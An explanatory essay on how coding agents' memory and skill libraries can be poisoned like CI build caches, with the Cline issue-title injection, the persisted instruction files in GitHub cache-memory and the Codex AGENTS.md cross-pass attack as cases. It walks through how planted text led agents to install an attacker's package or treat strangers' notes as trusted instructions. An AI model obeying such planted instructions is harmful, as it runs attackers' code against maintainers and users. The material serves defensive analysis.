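A software engineer might reply that none of this is new. Compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, are themselves programs built by earlier compilers. In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a lecture published in 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a corrupted compiler that passes its corruption on to the compilers it builds.

Thompson's altered compiler detects when it is compiling the program that checks users' passwords, and adds a secret password. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of the compiler, and adds both alterations to the new version. Once this compiler is built, its author can delete the alterations from the source code. Every later version built with it will still contain them, but a reader of the source will find nothing wrong.

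The reply refutes the strongest version of the claim about agents. Software contamination that reproduces itself existed long before agents, as did contamination that survives the deletion of the original. There are real attempts as well as a thought experiment, since the TanStack malware tried to publish infected versions of its victims' other packages.

Agents copy harmful code only some of the time, whereas Thompson's compiler copies its alterations every time. With DeepSeek and MiniMax, the infection died out almost at once without the originals. But agents are worse in that an attacker doesn't have to write code that does the copying, as Thompson and the npm attackers did. DeepSeek reproduced harmful code on 11.1% of tasks with nothing in the skill to make it do so. In the studies of poisoned tasks and records, the attackers relied on the victim's own learning system to write the harmful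 rule.

The larger difference is in the remedy. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a test for Thompson's attack. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares this second build with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. If the build process is exactly repeatable and neither compiler is corrupt, the two files are identical. The test again checks whether the output stays the same, and it depends on having source code that people can read and that determines the correct output.

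A skill library has no such reference. Each skill is itself the source, and the agent made it from earlier skills and task records that may also be contaminated. The owner can restore a copy of the library from before the attack, but has to work out when the attack began and loses every skill the agent has written since.

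## Agents inside CI pipelines: where the two channels meet

Agents that run as CI jobs allow a more direct test of whether a skill library works like a build cache, because they work on the same runners and can use the same caches as the jobs that build and publish software. The comparison can be doubted because a build job runs whatever files it restores from the cache, while a model reads a saved note and may ignore it.

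### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in an editor such as VS Code or run from the command line. It has been installed about five million times. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub Actions workflow that started Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue. To save the maintainers some work, the agent was supposed to look into the issue and write a first response.

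According to Khan's *Clinejection*, anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow's agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could add their own.

An ordinary labeling script does only what its maintainers programmed, but an agent that can run commands may follow instructions in a stranger's text. The workflow therefore gave strangers a way to run code in Cline's CI system, even though it never tested pull requests.

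Khan tried this on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, his issue title got the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, to install a package he had prepared. Installing a package can automatically run a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first.

The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only other secret in the job was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. But the job ran in the context of the main branch, so it could still write to main's cache.

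### From an issue title to the nightly release

Cline published an experimental version every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, using a job that restored its packages from the main branch's cache. An attacker could use the agent's job to poison the cache entries that the nightly job would restore, as Khan had done at Angular. The attacker only had to open one issue, and that night the altered packages would run in a job that held Cline's publishing tokens.

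The job for full releases did not use the cache, but this did not protect them, because the tokens for the experimental nightly releases could publish full releases too. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both versions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line tool as the same package.

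Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. The only reply was a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline fixed the workflows the same day. It removed the agent, stopped using caches in the jobs that handled publishing credentials, and replaced its tokens. Two days later, Cline told Khan that it had checked every release since December 21 and found no unauthorized ones.

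### The release of February 17

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Cline then discovered that on February 9 it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 10, an anonymous person had emailed Khan saying they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan had passed the warning on.

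The only change in version 2.3.0 was a script that installed OpenClaw, a personal agent, alongside Cline. Corgea's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script*, which reproduces Cline's security advisory, describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious. An attacker with the same token could have installed something much worse.

The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, estimates that the version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline deprecated it. Cline also published a clean version and revoked the right token. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed users' data.

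Cline now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials from GitHub, so there is no permanent npm token to steal or forget to revoke. TanStack used a similar arrangement, but it did not stop the attacker there three months later.

### How the token was probably stolen

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the person behind the February 17 release exploited the flaw Khan had found. Khan writes only that this "presumably" happened. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), another copy of the advisory, attributes the release to a compromised token but doesn't explain how the token was compromised.

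The best evidence comes from Cline's CI records, which show that several nightly jobs failed between January 31 and February 3. In those jobs, a clean-up step that almost never fails stopped without producing any output. Khan recognized this as a side effect of a cache-poisoning tool he had released to demonstrate his earlier research. The restored cache entry also seemed to lack the packages it should have contained. The job that published to npm failed in the same way.

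Someone probably poisoned Cline's cache about a week before Khan's disclosure. How they were able to write to it is less clear. Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route, but he has no issue or agent log showing that the attacker used it.

| Step | Evidence | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue could make the agent run code | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository | Confirmed on the copy |
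| Someone poisoned the cache used by the nightly jobs | Unusual failures in Cline's CI records | Probable |
| The attacker got in through the agent | The agent was open to anyone and could write to the cache | Inferred |
| The poisoned cache led to the theft of the npm token | The timing, and the failure of the npm publishing job | Inferred |
| Someone used an exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's statement and its advisory | Confirmed |

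Even if the attacker used another route, Khan's test shows that a single line of text can make an agent with command access run a stranger's code. Together with his earlier attacks on Angular, the test is strong evidence that such an agent can poison a build cache. But this case is little help in understanding agents' memories, because the planned attack doesn't depend on anything the agent remembers. The nightly job would run the altered packages without any model reading them first.

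### An agent's memory in the Actions cache

GitHub Agentic Workflows brings the two kinds of store closer together. A maintainer describes a task in a text file, and the system turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow that runs an agent. According to GitHub, every agent run is also an ordinary Actions run.

An agent that reviews issues every day may need to know which ones it has already handled. The system's cache-memory feature saves a folder of the agent's files in the Actions cache and restores it in the next run, where the agent can read and change the files. GitHub's *MemoryOps*, a guide to using memory in these workflows, suggests letting the first run choose a structure that later runs "read and evolve".

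According to GitHub's *Cache Memory*, the default key for the memory folder is the workflow's name followed by a number unique to the run. A new run therefore never finds an exact match, so it restores the newest entry whose key begins with the workflow's name. A build job needs this fallback only when its dependency list has changed, but an agent workflow normally restores its memory this way.

This makes poisoning easier in one respect. At Cline, an attacker first had to push the genuine entries out of the cache. With cache-memory, a run that saves a harmful file creates a new entry, and the next run automatically loads that entry instead of the older, clean ones.

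If a maintainer chooses a custom key, the fallback can go further, dropping one part of the key at a time until only the first word is left. For example, a workflow that finds nothing under "calendar-triage-" would next try "calendar-". It could then restore memory saved by the "calendar-accounts" workflow and act on notes from a task with a different purpose and permissions.

A harmful file can outlast GitHub's seven-day limit on unused cache entries because each run saves the whole folder again under a new key. If the workflow runs every day, the file is always in a recent entry.

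Suppose a workflow runs daily and a harmful note first enters its memory on day 1. That day's run restores the last clean entry, from day 0, and then saves a new entry containing the note. Later runs restore newer entries, so the clean one goes unused and GitHub deletes it after day 8. From then on, every entry in the cache contains the note. If the owner finds the note on day 10 and deletes only the newest entry, the next run restores the previous one, which also contains it. The owner has to delete every entry and start again, or clean the folder itself.

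GitHub also offers a feature called threat detection, which checks the agent's changes before saving them. The workflow restores the old folder, lets the agent change it, and uploads the result as an artifact, which the system saves to the cache only if it passes the check. Without threat detection, the workflow saves the changes automatically, according to GitHub Next, the company's research group. The check can keep a harmful file from reaching later runs, but only if it recognizes the file as harmful, and scanners for harmful skills have had very uneven results at that.

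### Four levels of trust

An agent that reads only the maintainers' own work is less likely to save a stranger's instructions. GitHub Agentic Workflows can restrict what an agent reads by giving each issue, comment and pull request an integrity level, which depends mainly on who wrote it. GitHub defines four levels that a maintainer can choose as the minimum for a workflow:

| Minimum level | What the agent may read |
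|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | The above, plus items from the project's owners, members and collaborators, from trusted automated accounts, and from certain other sources |
| Unapproved | The above, plus items from outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything except items from users the project has blocked |

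The system removes anything below the minimum level before the model sees it. In public repositories, the minimum is the approved level unless the maintainer sets another. Private repositories have no automatic filter.

Khan became a contributor at GitHub and PyTorch by fixing typos, but that would not have made his later proposals "approved". Once maintainers merge a change, though, its text belongs to the highest level, even if a stranger wrote it. The levels therefore depend on how well maintainers review changes.

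A workflow that sorts issues from strangers has to read what they write, so it can't use the filter in full. GitHub suggests the filter's lowest level for jobs such as spam detection and warns maintainers not to apply the results without review. These workflows are also the most likely to save something harmful.

On March 29, 2026, GitHub extended the levels to cache-memory. Each level now has its own storage branch, so a workflow with a minimum of "approved" uses different memory from one with a minimum of "none". The update discarded all existing memory because nothing recorded which level it came from.

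GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced that a run at the unapproved level could no longer read data written by a run at the merged level. This keeps a less trusted agent from seeing a more trusted agent's notes, which is useful if the notes are confidential. Poisoning happens when a more trusted agent reads what a less trusted one wrote. The announcement doesn't cover that case, and neither do GitHub's documentation pages on cache-memory and integrity filtering.

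The design suggests that this direction is blocked too. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives general rules that an agent may read only material at or above its minimum level and may not write to anything above its own level. If both rules apply to memory, a stranger's influence can't pass from the lowest level to a higher one.

The names of the cache entries also suggest that the levels are kept separate. At the lowest level, the key includes the word "none" before the workflow's name. A run at the approved level would presumably look for a key with a different word and find a different entry. This protection fails if the fallback shortens the key enough to remove the level. Judging by the design, GitHub has probably blocked poisoning between levels, but nobody has published a test of this.

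### Planted files after five runs

The separate branches don't protect runs at the same level from each other. An early April 2026 report by the GitHub user szabta89, *Cache-memory commit pipeline persists executable files and instruction-shaped content across runs* (issue 1744 in the repository for the system's firewall), demonstrates this for the lowest level. It describes a test on version 0.65.6, which GitHub released after introducing the branches.

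In the test, one run wrote two files to its memory folder. One contained a false instruction to approve all pending pull requests, and the other was a small program marked executable. When the run ended, the system saved both files without examining them. The next run restored the folder and gave it to the agent as its memory.

After five runs, both files remained unchanged and the program was still marked as executable. An attacker could also work out the beginning of the cache key from the workflow's file name. The report concludes that anyone able to trigger one run could leave material available to every later run.

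The test proves that harmful files can pass from one run to the next, but not that an agent would obey them. The recorded results show only that the files were present. The report describes the agent reading the false instruction as memory, but doesn't record it approving a pull request or running the program. Experiments with harmful skills and notes make it likely that some agents would sometimes follow such files, though this test can't show how often.

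The attacker also doesn't automatically gain more authority. By default, the memory belongs to one workflow, so the later run usually has the same permissions as the run the attacker influenced. But the attacker can now affect work they had no part in. If Monday's run reviews a stranger's issue and Tuesday's reviews a maintainer's request, the stranger can influence the answer to the maintainer. The danger is greater when workflows share a store. *MemoryOps* recommends a different kind of memory, kept in a Git branch, for passing data between workflows. A harmful note there could reach a workflow with more authority than the one that wrote it.

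GitHub had already fixed a more serious problem in the same folder. Because the folder is a Git repository, an attacker could plant hooks, programs that Git runs automatically at certain points. A planted hook could take over the machine before the agent read anything. After the fix, a planted program runs only if the agent or another part of the workflow starts it.

The report proposes four further changes:

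- remove the permission to run from restored files
- reject or quarantine text that looks like instructions before saving it
- give the agent structured records instead of direct access to old files
- stop restoring memory that is older than a set limit, such as one day

The first change is simple, but an agent could still open the program as text and run its contents another way. The second would catch a line that begins "New instruction" but could miss the same instruction written as an ordinary sentence. The plausible workspace notes that Wu, Yan and colleagues tested in *Hiding in Plain Sight* would be hard to catch with a list of suspicious phrases. Structured records would reduce the problem more, because an agent that needs only a list of finished issue numbers has no reason to restore a page of prose.

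GitHub already lets maintainers restrict which file types memory may contain, but it allows all types by default. A rule that allows only text files would exclude the program but still accept the false instruction.

On April 7, 2026, the issue page linked to no fix. GitHub's security design assumes that an adversary may try to corrupt the memory or state of other parts of the system. But in November 2026, the security advice in *MemoryOps* covered only the danger of storing secrets and personal data. A maintainer who follows this advice closely could still give an agent memory that strangers can influence.

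### Two passes of a Codex workflow

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Novee Security researcher Elad Meged presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including a case in which an agent treated planted text as trusted instructions. He had tested each company's agent in that company's own repository with the default settings. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports the main findings.

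OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, in a workflow with two passes that shared a workspace. An attacker could get the first pass to write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex loads when it starts. The second pass, which had more authority, would then load the file and treat the attacker's text as trusted instructions.

All three conditions for a cross-run channel were present if each pass counts as a separate run of the agent. The first pass was open to outside influence and could write to the workspace. The second pass read the workspace and acted on the file without checking who had written it. A text file was enough for the attack, so the attacker didn't need to alter a package or a compiler.

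The Codex workflow answers the objection about models more directly than the other two cases, because the model read the text and the software around it presented that text as instructions to follow. At Cline, the stored files would have run without a model reading them, and the cache-memory test stopped before the agent acted. Meged found the same general mistake in all three companies' agents. One part of the system marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that decision with more authority than the first check had accounted for.

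The Codex case also supports the argument for fresh environments. OpenAI fixed the workflow by splitting it into isolated jobs, so the second pass no longer started in a workspace that the first had changed. The jobs shared no cache or other route through which the harmful file could reach the second pass.

According to Underhill (2026, *Black Hat 2026*), OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. But the change to OpenAI's repository didn't protect other projects with similar workflows, which the researchers warned could still be vulnerable.

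### Agents with one owner

An agent inside CI that uses cache-memory keeps its notes in the same storage as build packages, and later runs retrieve the notes with the same kind of key. Its owner therefore has good reason to treat the agent's memory as a cache that outsiders may be able to poison.

The evidence is weaker for a personal agent that never runs in a CI system. Strangers can open issues on public repositories, and a workflow may start an agent for each one. A personal agent might see a stranger's text only when its owner opens an email or a web page. An attacker would also find it harder to learn what a personal agent saves and when the agent will next use it. At Cline, the workflow files were public, so anyone could read the cache keys and the time of the nightly release.

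None of the three cases involved a harmful skill that an agent had written from its own experience, either. The claim that personal agents can poison their skill libraries still rests mainly on experiments such as those by Mao and colleagues.

But a personal agent may be harder to investigate. Khan could examine Cline's failed jobs because GitHub had kept public records of them, and those records are the main reason to think someone poisoned the cache. If a personal agent keeps its notes in a folder with no history, its owner may not be able to tell which task added a harmful sentence or which later tasks relied on it.

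## What agents and build systems lose when nothing persists

Deleting a build cache mainly slows a project down, but an agent that loses its skills and notes can also do worse on its next task.

How much an agent loses when nothing persists depends largely on who wrote its useful skills. If people wrote them, the owner can keep a reviewed copy that no task can change, and lose little by deleting every workspace. If the agent wrote them during earlier tasks, deleting the workspace also deletes the skills that made the agent better.

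### How much time a cache saves

Caches save less time than people tend to expect. *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (Ghaleb, da Costa and Zou, 2026) examined 513,384 builds from 1,279 projects on Travis CI, a service similar to GitHub Actions. Only 30% of the projects used a cache. The study compared build times before and after each of these projects turned caching on, and its method gave a result for three quarters of them. Among those, builds became significantly shorter in 33% and longer in 17%, with no clear change in the other 50%.

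A cache can slow a build down because saving it takes time. A typical build restored its cache in about two seconds but needed 12 seconds to upload the new version, and 97% of builds uploaded one. Running the build and its tests usually took much longer than installing packages, so even a perfect cache could save only a small part of the total time.

These figures come from builds run in 2016 or earlier, and all the projects used Ruby or Java. Some projects were also adding code and tests when they adopted caching, which may have hidden any time that caching saved.

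Caches need upkeep too. Hasan and colleagues counted 2,494 changes to cache settings in the repositories that used caching, about nine per repository. In build and test jobs, developers who adjusted a setting often adjusted it again within three or four days. When they removed a cache from a test job, they next added a new one 30% of the time, usually immediately. Many removals were therefore replacements by developers who still wanted a cache. Hasan and colleagues leave open whether these adjustments make builds faster.

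### Why a release job can do without one

A test job runs whenever someone proposes or changes code, often while a developer waits for the result. A release job runs much less often. Suppose the calendar library has 200 test runs and one release a week, and its cache saves two minutes per run. The cache then saves 400 minutes a week in testing and two in releasing. If the maintainer turns it off only for releases, the project keeps more than 99% of the time saved and protects the job that holds the registry password.

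In the repositories that Hasan and colleagues studied, 37% of build jobs and 26% of test jobs used a cache, compared with 23% of release jobs.

Losing the cache matters more for a project that publishes after every merge, as TanStack did, or one that takes hours to compile. But few people would have minded if Cline's nightly release job had finished a few minutes later.

### Voyager with and without its library

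In an early test from 2023, Wang and colleagues ran their Minecraft agent, Voyager, with and without its skill library. Without the library, the agent tended to stop improving in the later stages. They credit the library with letting Voyager build complex skills from simpler ones.

Voyager's library also helped an agent that had not written it solve tasks it otherwise could not, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world. The benefit therefore came from the saved programs, which an owner can copy, and did not depend on one agent keeping its workspace.

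The survey also reports that Voyager discovered 73% fewer items without the model call that checked its work, so the quality of what an agent saves can matter as much as whether it saves anything.

Voyager is now mainly of historical interest. It used GPT-4 and was tested in Minecraft, which suits a skill library unusually well because players make advanced items out of simpler ones.

### Skills written by people

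More recently, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, including office work, science and programming, with and without skills that people had written for that kind of work. Automatic tests decided whether each attempt passed. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and none took much longer.

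The largest gains came where the agent needed a specialist procedure. In a task to identify flood risks from river measurements, agents without a skill invented their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that described the US Geological Survey's standard method and how to calculate it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Natural science gained 28.8 points overall, compared with 11.6 for software engineering and 9.7 for mathematics, where models' training already covers more of the usual methods.

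The agent achieved this gain without a persistent workspace. Each attempt ran in a new container, which the researchers deleted afterwards. The agent found the skills in a folder people had prepared, so the setup was close to a read-only library with disposable workspaces.

An ordinary owner will probably see a smaller gain. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, chose skills of well above average quality, and gave the agents only a few to choose from. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used the same benchmark but made agents pick the right skills out from distracting ones or search a collection of 34,000. Performance fell substantially, even when the good skills were available. This favors a small, well-chosen library over one that keeps everything.

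Longer instructions weren't better either. In *SkillsBench*, compact skills added 19.0 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7.

### Skills an agent writes on the spot

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote a skill for it without solving the task. An agent in a new session then attempted the task with that skill. The table gives the pass rates.

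| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found a smaller loss of 1.3 points.

In 10 of 12 attempts that the researchers examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the new skill. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the attempt before the agent produced an answer. Some skills also gave bad advice. In a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the agent's skill omitted a cross-check that the human-written one contained, and its script accepted an implausible result.

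This result doesn't show what a library built up over months is worth to its owner because, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. It is better evidence about an agent that starts from nothing every time and tries to prepare its own instructions. It gives some support to the claim that relearning introduces fresh errors, although such an agent could skip the preparation.

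### Skills improved through practice

Agents write much better skills if they can practice. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted a task, studied its failures and revised the skill up to four times. A separate reviewing agent rejected versions that changed nothing important or that the working agent never opened. The system also revised its own instructions for improving skills.

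The tests used Codex with GPT-6 Luna on 83 tasks from *SkillsBench*. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so the figures below can be compared with each other but not directly with those above.

| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Written by people | Written once by the agent | Improved through practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 92.0% |
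| Media production (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 51.1% | 84.4% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 29.1% | 47.3% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 67.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 60.7% |

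This is the best evidence that an agent's own skills can be worth keeping. Overall, they did better than human-written skills. Their lead was very large in mathematics, but that result is based on five tasks. Human-written skills were better in natural science, finance and cybersecurity. One possible reason is that an agent can learn from practice how to fix a program that fails a test, but can't easily learn which method a profession expects.

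Practice is also expensive. Each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and 66,000 output tokens. Writing all 83 again would take about 720 million input tokens, and an owner who deleted and rewrote them every week would pay for that many each week.

But the owner doesn't have to delete them. The finished skills are ordinary folders of instructions and scripts. The agent can practice separately from its daily work, and a person can then review the skills and make them available read-only. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing them before deployment. Their method needs tasks that a program can score reliably, which rules out much everyday work.

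### When practice teaches the wrong lesson

Good results on some tasks don't always carry over to new ones. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) used Qwen3-Coder-480B to test five methods that repeatedly revise skills, along with skills the model wrote only once. The six benchmarks included spreadsheet editing, bug fixing and health questions.

Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved the agent's score on the training tasks. Only five of those kept the whole improvement on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Ten of the 36 skills made the agent perform worse on the new tasks than it did with no skill. In one case, a sensible rule to create a summary file when the task required one had become a rule to always create one. That change raised the training score by five points and lowered the test score by five.

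Piao and colleagues then tried keeping much less. Their method retains only a short guide on how to write skills, covering, for example, how to read a task and check the result. For each new task, the agent uses the guide to write a skill for that task's files, then deletes the skill afterwards. The method scored highest on all six benchmarks, beating the best alternative by 4.3 to 22.5 points.

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because its agent could check its work and retry once, while the others could not. The test sets were also small, with 17 to 40 tasks each. Even so, the result weakens the case for a growing library, because the guide stayed fixed and nothing the agent wrote for one task carried over to the next. It also shows that an agent can write useful skills on the spot if it has a good guide and a way to check its work.

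### An agent that starts over before every task

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that most directly measures what agents lose when they are wiped between tasks. Agents received 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. One version of the agent lost its history and skills before every task. The other kept both, received feedback after each task, and could write or revise skills.

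Across three models and five fields, the agent that kept its experience scored higher in 14 of 15 comparisons on tasks where both versions produced a valid answer. The average improvement was about 17%. The benefit varied a lot, and was largest in healthcare and smallest in mathematics.

Most of this improvement came from the agent's history and feedback rather than the skill library. Guan and colleagues tested two of the models in three fields with a third version of the agent, which kept its history and feedback but could not save skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent that started over averaged 0.469, the one with only history and feedback averaged 0.585, and the one that also maintained skills averaged 0.582.

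On average, deleting the skill library didn't reduce the improvement here, but only because the agent still had its history, which can carry a stranger's text into a later task just as a skill can. Deleting both would have lost the improvement.

The skills gave equal or better results on questions with one exact answer, and usually did on tasks where a program checked the agent's files. On open-ended questions, the agent usually did better with its history alone, perhaps because the skills made it follow earlier solutions too closely.

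The setup favors persistence because the researchers arranged the tasks so that earlier ones would help with later ones. Many real agents also get no reliable feedback after each task. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found only modest gains from methods that let agents adapt over time, and these varied by method. Giving agents a growing collection of skills instead of just those for the current task had almost no effect.

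Keeping fewer skills may be enough even for an agent that does learn. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) let agents learn from the first 50 tasks in each of Guan and colleagues' fields, then froze the library and tested it on the other 50. Limiting the library's growth kept it smaller, with comparable or better overall results.

### Long projects and the cost of starting over

People who want agents to keep their state can argue that each stage of a project depends on the earlier ones. Suppose an agent spends three weeks moving a calendar library to a new date format. By the second week, it needs to know which files it has changed, which approaches failed and why the maintainer rejected one of them. If it starts each day without that information, it has to read the code again and may repeat earlier mistakes. The owner pays for the repeated work, and each new attempt could introduce new errors.

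Guan and colleagues call building a comprehensive skill library by hand "fundamentally difficult and expensive", and Tao and colleagues' results suggest that in some fields doing so would not produce the best skills.

The argument about long projects is sound, but it supports keeping notes for each project, not a single memory for everything the agent does. The agent moving the library to a new date format doesn't need Monday's conversation with a stranger, and the agent reconciling the accounts doesn't need that conversation or the library project's notes. Much of a project's state can also stay in the code repository, where people can see and correct it.

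Keeping everything preserves mistakes as well as knowledge. The rule about summary files would have kept harming new tasks until someone removed it. Build caches have a similar problem. Ghaleb and colleagues found outdated files in the caches of 27% of projects. Travis CI's staff recommended clearing caches regularly, which solved most of the caching problems developers reported.

### What to keep for which tasks

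For specialist work with an established method, such as the flood analysis, the evidence favors a read-only library and disposable workspaces. Human-written skills provided large gains under almost exactly those conditions. For programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check, skills improved through practice may be better, but the owner can review and freeze those too. The practice and review take extra work, but they have to be repeated only when the skills need updating.

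An agent loses the most from wiping when it does a long series of related tasks and gets useful feedback on each. A fixed library can't contain what the agent has just learned, and Guan and colleagues' results suggest that this recent experience matters more than the skills the agent writes from it. An owner who wipes such an agent gives up a real improvement, at least until someone turns the experience into a reviewed skill.

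A lack of persistence does little harm on a single task unrelated to earlier ones. The evidence is weakest for projects that last weeks, because none of these experiments followed an agent through one.

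## Controls on what may be saved and who may read it

An owner who wants an agent to keep what it learns has to make the store safe instead of deleting it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published a rule for this in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, which gives each program and piece of data a level based on how far it can be trusted. Under Biba's strict policy, a program may read only data at its own level or higher and write only to data at its own level or lower.

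In the calendar library, the release job has a high level and a job testing a stranger's code has a low one. The test job may restore packages that a trusted run saved, but it may not save anything where the release job reads from. The release job must also not restore anything the test job saved.

Applying the policy strictly would keep a stranger's good bug fix at the lowest level forever. Working systems therefore need an exception, which usually allows a person to inspect low-level material and raise its level. A maintainer does this when merging a pull request.

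### Who may write to the cache

On June 26, 2026, GitHub applied the write limit to the default branch's cache. According to GitHub, a job's cache credential is now read-only if the job runs in the default branch's context and someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event. If such a job tries to save to the cache, it logs a warning and continues.

Runs started by any of seven triggers can still write to main's cache. The most common triggers are a push to the branch, a schedule and a manual start. The others are a request from another program, the deletion of a branch or tag, a package event and a website build. Runs triggered by an ordinary pull request or a release can also save entries, but not in main's cache.

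The change would have stopped the attack on TanStack at 11:29, when the job saved its poisoned entry. It leaves other routes open, as the table shows.

| What starts the run | What an outsider controls | Can the run save to main's cache now? |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request handled in main's context, as at TanStack | The code that the job builds | No |
| A new issue, as with Cline's agent | The issue's title | No |
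| A merge to main | A package the project installs, if someone has tampered with it | Yes |
| A nightly schedule | The issues that an agent reads | Yes |

The last row matters most for agents. Suppose a maintainer runs an issue-sorting agent once a night instead of whenever an issue arrives. The agent still reads text from strangers, but GitHub lets it write to the cache because a schedule started the run. GitHub's rule depends on who can start a run, so it doesn't account for strangers' text that can influence the agent after the run has started.

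For a skill library, the equivalent limit is to stop the agent from saving skills directly. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in late 2026, agents run with read-only permissions by default, and separate jobs with limited permissions make most changes (InfoQ, *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls*, 2026). A maintainer can give up this protection by granting the agent direct write permission or adding custom jobs. An agent could similarly hand each new skill to a separate program that determines where to store it, but this gives no protection if the program stores everything it receives.

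### Choosing read, write or none

The June change set one rule for every project. GitHub also developed a setting called cache-mode that lets a maintainer restrict a whole workflow or a single job. In the version GitHub asked developers to comment on, the setting can be write, read or none. The cache service enforces the setting by checking the job's credential, so no script inside the job can get around it.

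Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, reported in September that GitHub Actions now supports the setting. The proposal made "write" the default, so that existing workflows would keep working, and left controls for administrators to a later phase. With that default, the setting helps only maintainers who already know about the danger. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, notes that many of GitHub's recent protections are optional for existing organizations. In 2023, GitHub likewise made the ordinary repository token read-only by default, but only for new organizations and repositories.

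In the proposal's examples, GitHub gave a release job write access so that it could fill the cache, and the same job used cached packages before publishing to npm. A developer who replied to the proposal pointed out that an ordinary nightly build with write access could poison that cache. Restricting which jobs may write to the cache does not protect a release job that reads what a less secure job wrote. The safest setting for a job that publishes is "none", and losing the cache there matters little because releases are rare.

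GitHub also suggested "none" for agent workflows that don't need the cache. An agent that uses cache-memory can't follow this advice, because it has to restore its notes from the same cache.

A store can also have too many readers. Depot, a CI provider, once let every repository in an organization read cache entries saved by any other. *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) announced that only the repository that saved an entry could read it, partly to keep public and private repositories from mixing their files. Depot deleted every old entry that had no repository recorded. A company that shares one skill library among all its agents is in the same position as Depot before the change. It could give support and payroll agents separate libraries, but a harmful skill written during payroll work would still reach later payroll tasks.

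### Keeping strangers' code out of trusted jobs

Some of GitHub's changes make the cache harder to reach without changing the cache itself. In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of checkout, the standard step that fetches source code. According to GitHub, in jobs that run with the main repository's privileges, this version refuses to fetch code from a pull request that comes from an outsider's copy of the repository. A maintainer who needs the old behavior has to add an option with "unsafe" in its name, which a reviewer can easily spot.

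The block covers only this step and the most common triggers. A workflow can still fetch the same code with an ordinary command, or fetch code from an unrelated repository. The block also doesn't cover jobs that start when someone comments on an issue. Khan's second attack on Angular fetched no code, because he put his command in a branch name.

GitHub planned to extend the block to older versions of the step on July 16 but postponed the change on July 15. Projects that had pinned the step to an exact version would not have received it automatically.

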